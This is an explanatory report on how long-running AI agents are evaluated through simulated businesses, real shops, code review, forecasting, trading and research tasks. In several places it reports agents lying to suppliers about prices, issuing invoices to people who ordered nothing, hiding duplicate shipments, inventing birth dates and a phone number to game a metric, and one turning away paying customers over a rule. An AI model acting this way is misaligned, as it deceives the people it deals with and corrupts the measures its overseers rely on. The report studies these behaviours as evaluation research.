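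Length can also help an agent by giving it time to learn. In its best vending run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discovered that sales rise at weekends, a pattern the human player missed. But most models fail to use this time to get better at bargaining. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, and 16 of 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a lower price as the year went on.

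### Does collapse come from a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that input length could not fully explain why agents break down late in a run, although language models often do worse with longer input. They compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its input reached the 30,000-token limit. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its input had stopped growing.

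The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that does not show that a full memory causes collapse, since a model that uses fewer messages per day would both fill its memory and collapse at a later date.

Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and it did worse with more. If agents collapsed mainly because old messages had dropped out of their history, more history should have helped. In the logs, the trouble starts with a misread delivery. Both findings suggest that poor judgement about the present situation mattered more than forgetting, at least in early 2025. The experiment covered one fairly weak model, so forgetting may still hurt others.

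### What changed in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025 and based the changes on what had gone wrong with its real vending machines. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or switch the terms after making an attractive offer, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

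A run now lasts a full year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and the score is only the money in the bank at the end. The agent's instructions include both rules, so it has a reason to sell its stock in time. The change also closes the loophole for idle agents, because the starting $500 covers only 250 days of fees and an agent that does nothing goes bankrupt before the year ends.

Runs have become much longer. They now take 3,000 to 6,000 messages and produce an average of 60 to 100 million tokens of output. One year costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra, which limits how many runs anyone can afford.

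In September 2026, Andon Labs ranked GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5.2 was only twelfth, with $9,628, although it tops the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times what the leader made. That estimate is a calculation, not the result of a person playing.

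The best agents no longer collapse. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and stand out by getting good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Among these agents, the score therefore probably measures buying skill more, and long-term coherence less, than it did in 2025.

### Partial credit and checkpoints

A long task graded only as pass or fail gives little information when most runs fail. One remedy is partial credit. Google's benchmark for Android programming has 30 tasks, and Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists two figures for each model. GPT-6 Astra solves 28.0% of the tasks, but its completion rate, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, is 82.2%. The completion rate distinguishes a near miss from no progress, but it is a poor guide to usefulness because an app that lacks one essential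 part may not work.

Scoring an agent by its bank balance gives partial credit automatically, but it reduces everything the agent did to one number. Fan and colleagues therefore report six other measures, including negotiation, avoidance of fraud and learning over the year. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of 18 models, turning 100,000 yuan into an average of 1,431,425, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud.

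For each extra measure, the designers must decide what good work looks like during the run, and they can be wrong. Shi and colleagues measure how consistently an agent stays active by taking its least active 30 days of the year and calculating the share of 12-hour periods with at least one tool call. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.4% in a simple scaffold and made 40,890 yuan. Qwen3.7-Max, in a scaffold with more planning and memory, scored 22.2% but made 59,460 yuan. The measure helps identify agents that become inactive, but a benchmark that scored agents on it would reward pointless tool calls.

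Evaluators can also score the unfinished work at set times. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks in areas such as software and scientific research, each with at least 12 hours of working time. The agent can submit its work to a separate grader at any time and get feedback. The harness also scores a copy of the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. These hidden checkpoints show when an agent improved, which a final score doesn't show. Comparing runs over time, the ByteDance team found that agents did better with one continuous run than with several fresh starts, so they were using what they had learned.

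Every checkpoint means running the grader again, which is expensive if a person does the grading. An agent can also score badly at a checkpoint even though its work is sensible. For example, a vending agent that has just bought stock for the summer has little cash, so it would get a low score if it were graded on cash that evening. *EdgeBench* avoids such dips by plotting the best score so far, but that line can never fall, so it also hides any damage the agent does later.

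### When the simulated people make mistakes

In τ-bench, an inconsistent simulated customer could make an agent fail even if it acted correctly. This problem is worse in a simulated business, where an agent may exchange hundreds of emails with suppliers and each price affects how much it can buy next.

Some of these errors are random. A supplier played by a language model may offer different prices in otherwise identical runs. Evaluators can reduce this noise by averaging over more runs, but averaging does not help when the supplier is consistently too easy to persuade. Fan and colleagues warn that an eloquent agent can talk such a supplier into selling below its minimum price, so that the test starts to measure skill at manipulating language models.

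Andon Labs found that some agents benefited from this kind of credulity. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. A real wholesaler might have believed it too, but could also have asked for an invoice or known what competitors charge. Lying was not necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra made far more money than Opus 5.5 and, according to Andon Labs, never lied in these tests.

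An unconvincing simulation can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that the suppliers were fake and took one supplier's closure for a trap. 新智元 reports that the model placed only small orders, which do not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the model's low rank, since it also bargained weakly.

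Formulas can also be flawed in ways that penalize sensible pricing. If GPT-4o sets the typical price of a drink too low, an agent in Vending-Bench that charges the true market price will lose sales. In some product categories of E-Commerce Bench, demand is highest at the typical price, so pricing below that level reduces sales, and an agent has to unlearn the ordinary assumption that discounts attract customers.

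Fan and colleagues address the problem of credulous suppliers by separating the decision from the conversation. A program with fixed rules sets each supplier's minimum price, decides how to respond to each offer, and concedes less to an agent that gives way quickly. A language model then puts the decision into words. If the model writes the wrong price, the software blocks the deal. Two agents that make the same offers therefore get the same prices.

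Some noise remains because the suppliers' wording still varies between runs. About a quarter of the suppliers are frauds, and the agent has to recognise many of them by their wording. The program also reads only the offers in an agent's message, so unlike in real bargaining, a good argument has no effect on the price.

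## What can serve as a real outcome, and what does each kind measure?

A simulated supplier may be too easy to persuade, and a formula for customer demand may be wrong. Evaluators can avoid both problems by letting people and events outside the test decide the result. They can count the money an agent earns, ask the person responsible for a piece of work whether to accept it, see whether a client approves or pays, or wait for an event that settles a forecast or a trade.

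### Money earned

When the outcome is profit, the score is revenue minus costs over the length of the test. Nobody has to judge the quality of the agent's work, because the revenue comes from customers' payments, which the bank records. The designers still have to decide which costs count and when the test ends, and either decision can change which agent wins.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, the agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff over Slack. The customers and their money were real, but the supply side was partly staged. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the shelves.

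The shop lost money. The steepest drop came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought many of them and sold them at a loss. Anthropic also describes mistakes that are harder to find in the accounts. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. The accounts don't show the missed profit of up to $85 because they record only completed sales. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up.

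In the second phase, Claudius used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss became rare. The profit figures can't show why, because too much changed at once. Claudius got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always displayed what each item had cost. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A second agent took over custom merchandise, which often sold at a decent profit. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, and that would raise profit even if the agent had not improved.

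Anthropic had to look at individual decisions to judge one of these changes, a "CEO" agent that supervised Claudius, and suspects that the business became profitable despite that agent. After Anthropic added the CEO, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole price of an item. The CEO denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

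People also protected the shop from some of its agents' decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, describes a case involving more money. During a promotion, one agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. It estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. It then asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. The seven machines had made more than $14,000 in sales by August 2025, but none made a meaningful profit, even with regular help of this kind. Any profit made under such supervision is partly due to the supervisors.

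It also depends on the customers. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the setups from both phases in their own newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt. The agents had much the same failings in both places, but office staff who want the shop to survive produce a different balance from reporters who want to break it.

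Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026, it opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, with human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. That spending included one-off opening costs, 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs says Mona repeats orders because earlier ones drop out of the text the model can see. By November, the opening costs could no longer explain much of the loss. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. A good human manager might also struggle to make money at that address, and without a comparable café under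 human management, nobody can tell how much of the loss Mona caused.

The fees for running Mona's model match or exceed the café's revenue on many days, so it matters whether the accounts include them. That choice would also greatly change the results in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Its seven agents spent about $360 from their business accounts in 72 hours, while the fees for running their models came to around $2,800.

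The most direct contest for profit so far is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), from December 2026. Three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 businesses lost money. The models had to think of the ideas, build the websites and find the customers themselves. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds.

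| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, and an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra had concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable plan, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. A 77-hour test rewards this pessimism because advertising costs money on the first day, while repeat customers and a reputation come much later, if at all. Claude Fable 5.2's business selling printed funeral programmes earned $338 from two sales, almost half of the model's revenue, but also made the largest loss in the contest.

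The order of the first two models could also easily be luck. Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable's, but results varied so much across the five businesses that this difference has a standard error of about $88. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce, and researchers usually look for a difference about twice that large before they believe a result. The Christmas shopping season added another element of chance, since one of the businesses that sold something was called Santa Picked Up.

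The steps before profit give firmer evidence about selling skill. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and Faisal reports that 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

### Acceptance by the owner of the work

A software project's maintainers decide which changes enter its code. They have to keep working with the code they accept, so they care whether a change is readable and follows the project's conventions as well as whether it works. SWE-bench judges changes by the project's tests instead of the maintainers' decisions.

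To measure the difference, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 repairs by agents using five models. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, but on private copies of the code. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They either accepted each one or asked for changes and gave a reason.

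The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged into their main code, and accepted only 68% of them. Much of the disagreement with the original merge decisions seems to be about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of these repairs as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automated tests, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests, even after allowing for their own inconsistency.

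Some repairs were rejected only because the code was untidy. Others didn't fix the bug or broke something else, and the tests had missed this. The reasons for rejection also show progress that test scores don't measure, such as the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was mostly in code quality.

METR counted every repair that failed the tests as rejected, although OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark had found many tests that reject correct solutions. This assumption probably had little effect on the results for these three projects, because METR checked a small sample of the failures and found valid repairs for only one of 27 bugs. The adjustment is less certain because the 68% is based on only 47 human repairs, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

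A more serious limit is that the agents had one attempt and got no feedback. A human contributor whose code is untidy is told so and revises it, sometimes over several rounds. METR says that better prompting or feedback might solve many of the problems, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical, since nobody was going to merge the code. The study does show that a score of 60% on such tests did not mean that an agent could handle 60% of a project's bug reports unaided.

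Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, turned the maintainers' standard into a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, in which open-source maintainers wrote down what a change would need before they would merge it, and each task took more than 40 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with a list of the maintainers' criteria, which cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

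This arrangement moves the human judgement to the start. Writing the criteria takes a lot of labour, but it is done once, and every agent is then judged by the same criteria. METR's maintainers, by contrast, could not reliably agree with their own projects' decisions. But written criteria cover only the faults their writers foresaw, whereas a maintainer who reads an actual change can object to something nobody had thought of. FrontierCode's scores therefore predict acceptance rather than count merges.

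Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks than the previous version, with 89% more lines of code in the average reference solution. It also includes more kinds of work, such as security repairs. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores 0 for the whole task. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
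|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

The new tasks separate the six models far better, with scores spanning almost 22 points instead of less than 8. SWE-2 fell from third place to last, which suggests that skill at smaller repairs only weakly predicts skill at larger ones, or that the older tasks suited this model unusually well.

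The 45.5% score combines how often an agent clears the blocking criteria with the share of points it earns when it does, so it isn't the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. An agent would score 45% if it cleared the blocking criteria on 60% of tasks and earned 75% of the points on those tasks, or if it cleared them on 50% of tasks and earned 90% of the points. The difference matters to a maintainer, but the score alone doesn't show which of these agents a project would get.

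### Approval or payment by a client

A client judges whether the work is what they wanted. Most office and creative work has no equivalent of a test suite, so somebody has to look at every result. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are the best-known large-scale attempts to do this, and both rely on stand-ins for the client.

In both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare the agent's work with a human professional's. The best score is 86.0% on GDPval's public tasks but 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, mostly because the work differs. GDPval's assignments usually end in a document, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects end in an animation or a design that current agents struggle to make or even inspect.

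A score of 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points either way. The rise from six successful projects at the benchmark's release to 38 is far too large to be explained by chance, but a 2-point difference between two agents could easily be chance. The score also counts small and large jobs equally, so it doesn't measure the share of the freelancers' income that the agent could have earned.

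The judges are another source of error, especially when evaluators use language models instead of people to save money. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) measured how far three model judges agreed on tasks in which agents turn a visual design into a working website. It used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 with criteria written by a language model and 0.60 with criteria from experienced engineers, on the same 92 runs. The engineers had tied each criterion to something visible in the record, such as whether the agent defined the shared colours and fonts before it built the page. A kappa of 0.60 still leaves plenty of disagreement, and judges who agree with one another can all reach a different verdict from the client.

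Neither benchmark lets a client change their mind or send the work back. Epoch AI's tests, which Hong reported, came closer to real client work because the assignments were Epoch's own.

Payment needs no judge, but it comes too early to reveal much about quality. The 12 customers in MMM-Bench, who included builders wanting reports for energy permits, paid an average of $69. They ordered from a website and received the product afterwards, so their payment shows that the offer and the advertisement convinced them. Refunds, complaints and repeat orders would show whether the work was good, but a 77-hour contest leaves little time for them.

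### Events that resolve later

An agent can also make a prediction and wait. On ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people give probabilities for events that have not yet happened, and the scores follow as the answers become known. The main attraction is that no training data can contain the answer. A common measure is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09, and one who gives 60% scores 0.16.

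If the event doesn't happen, the first forecaster scores worse, 0.49 against 0.36, even if 70% was exactly right. Only a large number of questions can average out this luck. Suppose every event truly has a 70% chance, and one agent always answers 70% while another always answers 60%. The better agent's average advantage is 0.01 per question, but the advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes around 320 questions for the expected lead to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

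That is feasible, because one agent can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon and many of them resolve within weeks. But the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and fifty questions about the same election may provide little more information than one. Forecasting benchmarks also leave out questions without a clear and reasonably quick answer, which excludes many of the long-range questions people most want advice on.

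Trading contests score agents by profit, which is easy to understand, but each agent has only one history of profits, and it accumulates only in real time. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for about two and a half weeks, and Qwen3 Max finished first.

How much can such a result show? The *Sharpe ratio* is a trader's average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much this return varies from year to year (its standard deviation). A ratio of 1 is very respectable. If the true average is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then after T years the measured average has a standard error of σ/√T. The expected distance of the record from zero, counted in standard errors, is therefore

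t = μ / (σ/√T) = S × √T

where S is the Sharpe ratio. For S = 1, t reaches 1.96 when T = 1.96², or 3.84 years. An agent that is really this good needs almost four years of trading before its expected record differs from zero at the usual 95% level. Even then it has only an even chance of passing, since half of all such agents will have had worse luck than average. For an 80% chance, it needs almost eight years.

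After 17 days, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected t-statistic of 0.22 and a 59% chance of being ahead, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill. Picking the winner of a contest also favors lucky entrants. If six agents with no skill trade independently for 17 days, the best of them will on average show a yearly Sharpe ratio of nearly 6, which almost no professional sustains. First place in a contest this short is therefore almost worthless as evidence of skill.

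Checking the balance every minute doesn't help, because the average return depends only on where the account starts and ends. Comparing two good traders takes even longer. If their true ratios are 1 and 0.5 and their results are unrelated, the expected gap becomes significant after about 31 years, long after both models are out of use. Real markets are harder to test in than the formula implies, because it ignores sudden crashes and the fact that agents who all bet on rising prices win or lose together.

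Evaluators can learn more from a short trading contest by checking things other than profit, such as whether an agent kept to its own risk limits or understood its orders. Large losses from reckless borrowing can also show quickly that an agent trades badly. But evaluators can't tell in a few weeks which of the agents that avoid such losses are good at trading.

### Are real outcomes hard to game?

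Real outcomes are arguably hard to fake. An agent cannot edit the code that grades it if a customer does the grading, and it cannot have memorized next month's news. It is also hard to get strangers to pay. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment each had $300, a computer and a bank account, and were told to make as much money as possible. After 2,797 emails, they had no customers and no revenue.

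The agents' methods are less reassuring. One agent, based on Qwen 3.8, offered to check the quality of other people's code. When email providers began to limit its messages, it got around the limit through Stripe, a payment company that sends its own email with each invoice. It issued 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599, to people who had ordered nothing. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was a legitimate way to sell. An agent based on Grok 4.5 found the same workaround. It also took hundreds of addresses from a public thread of job seekers and wrote to them until one complained publicly.

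The invoices came to $12,431. If one recipient had paid $599 by mistake, the Qwen agent would have received real money and won the contest by a wide margin. Grok's agent recorded $5 of income that it had paid to itself. Bottleneck Labs excluded that $5 from the revenue figure, stopped the two agents and voided the invoices. People therefore had to decide which money counted, a judgement that using a real outcome was supposed to make unnecessary.

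An outcome is evidence only about the thing it counts. A bank balance shows how much money an agent has, but not how the agent obtained it. In Vending-Bench, where the suppliers are simulated, Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and that Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Both practices raise the balance. A real supplier would eventually notice and perhaps sue, but the cost would lower the score only if the test lasted long enough.

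METR warns that maintainers' standards for accepting changes may shift as agents write and review more of the code. If tired maintainers begin to accept changes with less scrutiny, the acceptance rate will rise even though the agents have not improved. A good Brier score may also not reflect a forecaster's own judgement, because forecasters can copy the odds from a betting market.

Evaluators can forbid particular methods, as MMM-Bench did with unsolicited messages, but the result then depends on how each agent interprets the rules. GPT-6.2 Astra took the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented dates of birth on registration forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false date of birth. Neon finished last, so its dishonesty didn't put it ahead in this case, but the ranking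 doesn't show which agents were dishonest.

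## What have open-world evaluations found?

Reading an agent's logs closely takes so long that an open-world evaluation usually covers only one or two tasks. CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is a project by researchers from universities, government, nonprofits and industry to run such evaluations regularly. In its first study, an agent published an app with very little help. In its second, agents with six days and thousands of dollars failed to produce research worth publishing.

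### Publishing an app

Many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, so Kapoor and colleagues focused on the steps needed to publish an app and kept the app itself simple. The agent had to sign the app digitally, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The team recorded whether Apple published the app and how often a person had to step in.

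The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for long-running tasks. It had almost unrestricted control of a virtual Mac, and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The agent then built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. They logged in to the Apple developer account, approved a two-factor security prompt (Apple stops software from clicking on these), restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and gave the final release approval, which Apple's rules require from a human. The fifth intervention was needed because of the agent's own mistake: it could not find the credentials that the team had given it earlier, and it asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent instead found a key file in the expected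 hidden folder and used it to keep checking the app's status without signing in. Kapoor and colleagues therefore describe the problem as poor memory over a long task, not an inability to handle logins.

The count of interventions leaves out the agent's other error, because the team found it only later, in the log. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent entered one that is reserved for use in fiction. The team had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent a number. Under that measure, asking for the number might have counted against the agent, but making one up did not.

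The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Almost all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, because the team had set the agent to wake up every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, without any instruction, the agent began handing these checks to subagents, separate instances of the model that did not carry the agent's full history. It also kept shorter notes, and the cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

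Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors, so approval is a weak sign of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the study could not test how the agent would respond to a rejection, and handling one may be the hardest part of the process.

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same method. A spammer would pay the setup cost once and wouldn't need to check on each app every five minutes. At $25 per app, model fees for a thousand submissions would be $25,000. One approval isn't enough to estimate how many of the thousand Apple would accept, but even the rejected ones would take up its reviewers' time.

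### Answering an unpublished research question

The second study concerns AI research, where success is much harder to define. Most tests of research ability ask an agent to improve a fixed number, such as a model's accuracy, so they don't test whether it can choose what to investigate. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weak test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, gave the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

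Kirgis and colleagues propose a third method, which they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. This avoids contamination, even when the agent has full internet access, because the paper's findings are neither in the model's training data nor on the web. The protection lasts only until the paper becomes public. One of the two papers in the study has since become public, so its question is no longer a clean test for models trained after that. Each new round therefore needs new unpublished papers.

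The first paper, which the team calls Personas, is about whether a chatbot's personality can be split into traits that researchers can control separately by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The second, TabPFN, is about a type of neural network that classifies rows in a table. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make the network less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

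For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw with $3,000 of model credit, further credit for renting graphics chips, and a time limit of five days that the team later extended to six. It could send drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee, and to three outside AI review tools. The papers' authors gave these scores:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
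|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 (reject) | 1/6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The reviewers explained the low marks. In the TabPFN run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap". In the Personas run, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa pointed out in his review that this could make the agent's control over the trait look better than it was.

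The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault that a person had to fix was a bug in OpenClaw. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful advice can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. The Personas agent found that training a model only on the style of such advice did not have this effect, a result that Africa considered significant.

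### Five ways the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failures. The first was poor judgement about what counts as publishable research. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and presented the negative results as substantial findings. They also responded to criticism without much creativity. They mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, even though the AI reviews contained many of the same objections as the human ones and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft.

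The third failure was that neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind the agent had looked for. It could have given the question to a subagent that had no record of the failed attempts. Fourth, the agents managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

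The last failure was what the team calls instruction drift, in which an agent acknowledges a rule and later ignores it. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page although the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

It is clearer what the agents did than why they did it. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or just stuck to an early belief. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure. This may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards writing up a negative result.

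### Could the graders be biased?

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which could affect their grades. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which the agent had never seen. Both reviewers are also coauthors of the CRUX study, and a member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, is an author of the TabPFN paper. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

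Bias probably did not decide the result. The page limit and the circular measure are faults regardless of who reviews the paper, and AI reviewers with no rival paper of their own made similar criticisms. That agreement is only modest evidence, because the agents' own reviewer rejected every paper it saw and might have rejected a good one too. A neutral expert could plausibly have given each paper one more point, but the scores would then have been 3 (borderline reject) and 2 (reject), still below acceptance. Hiding the agent's paper among human ones would be a fairer test in principle, but the authors would recognise their own work.

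Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews in full so that others could judge them. The original TabPFN paper was still unpublished, which kept the question uncontaminated. For the same reason, they withheld the agent's version of the paper and the detailed log of that run, so outsiders could not check the lower of the two scores against the agent's work.

### When should people help?

Evaluators deliberately help an agent past obstacles outside the ability under test to learn how far it could get under good conditions. But they have to decide which obstacles are irrelevant. Kapoor and colleagues admit that they made a judgement call about this when OpenClaw crashed. If the crash counts against the agent, which includes its scaffold, the app needed two avoidable interventions instead of one.

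In the research study, people worked around the OpenClaw bug, gave the agents an extra 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite papers that were almost unreadable. The extra time and the request for a rewrite helped with planning and writing, which are part of doing research. The papers were bad even with this help, which makes the agents' failure more convincing. If the papers had been good, the help would have made it harder to credit the agents.

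The number of interventions also depends on what counts as one. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a run on the TabPFN question and counted 57 messages from the human operator, who was there to solve operational problems and did not direct the research. They name the model as Claude Opus 4.7, so this may not be the run that Nguyen graded. They used language models to label each stage of the work and found mostly operational tasks and writing, with little sustained effort to generate hypotheses. This agrees with the CRUX study but is not an independent check, because both lead authors also worked on that study.

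### Would another model or scaffold have done better?

The bug in OpenClaw reset the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, erasing some of its working memory each time. To test whether the scaffold had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the model developer's own scaffold. The new agent clearly improved on the first by using realistic data, but its experiments were again too small, it made no original contribution, and its figures were badly formatted. It also misjudged its budget in the opposite direction, spending nearly all of the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused.

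The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, but a better scaffold might still help. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report by *Nature*, mentions an outside expert who thought the system had too few guardrails and that a more tightly constrained one would solve some of the problems. The CRUX team had tried something like this by asking Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done, and the underlying problems remained.

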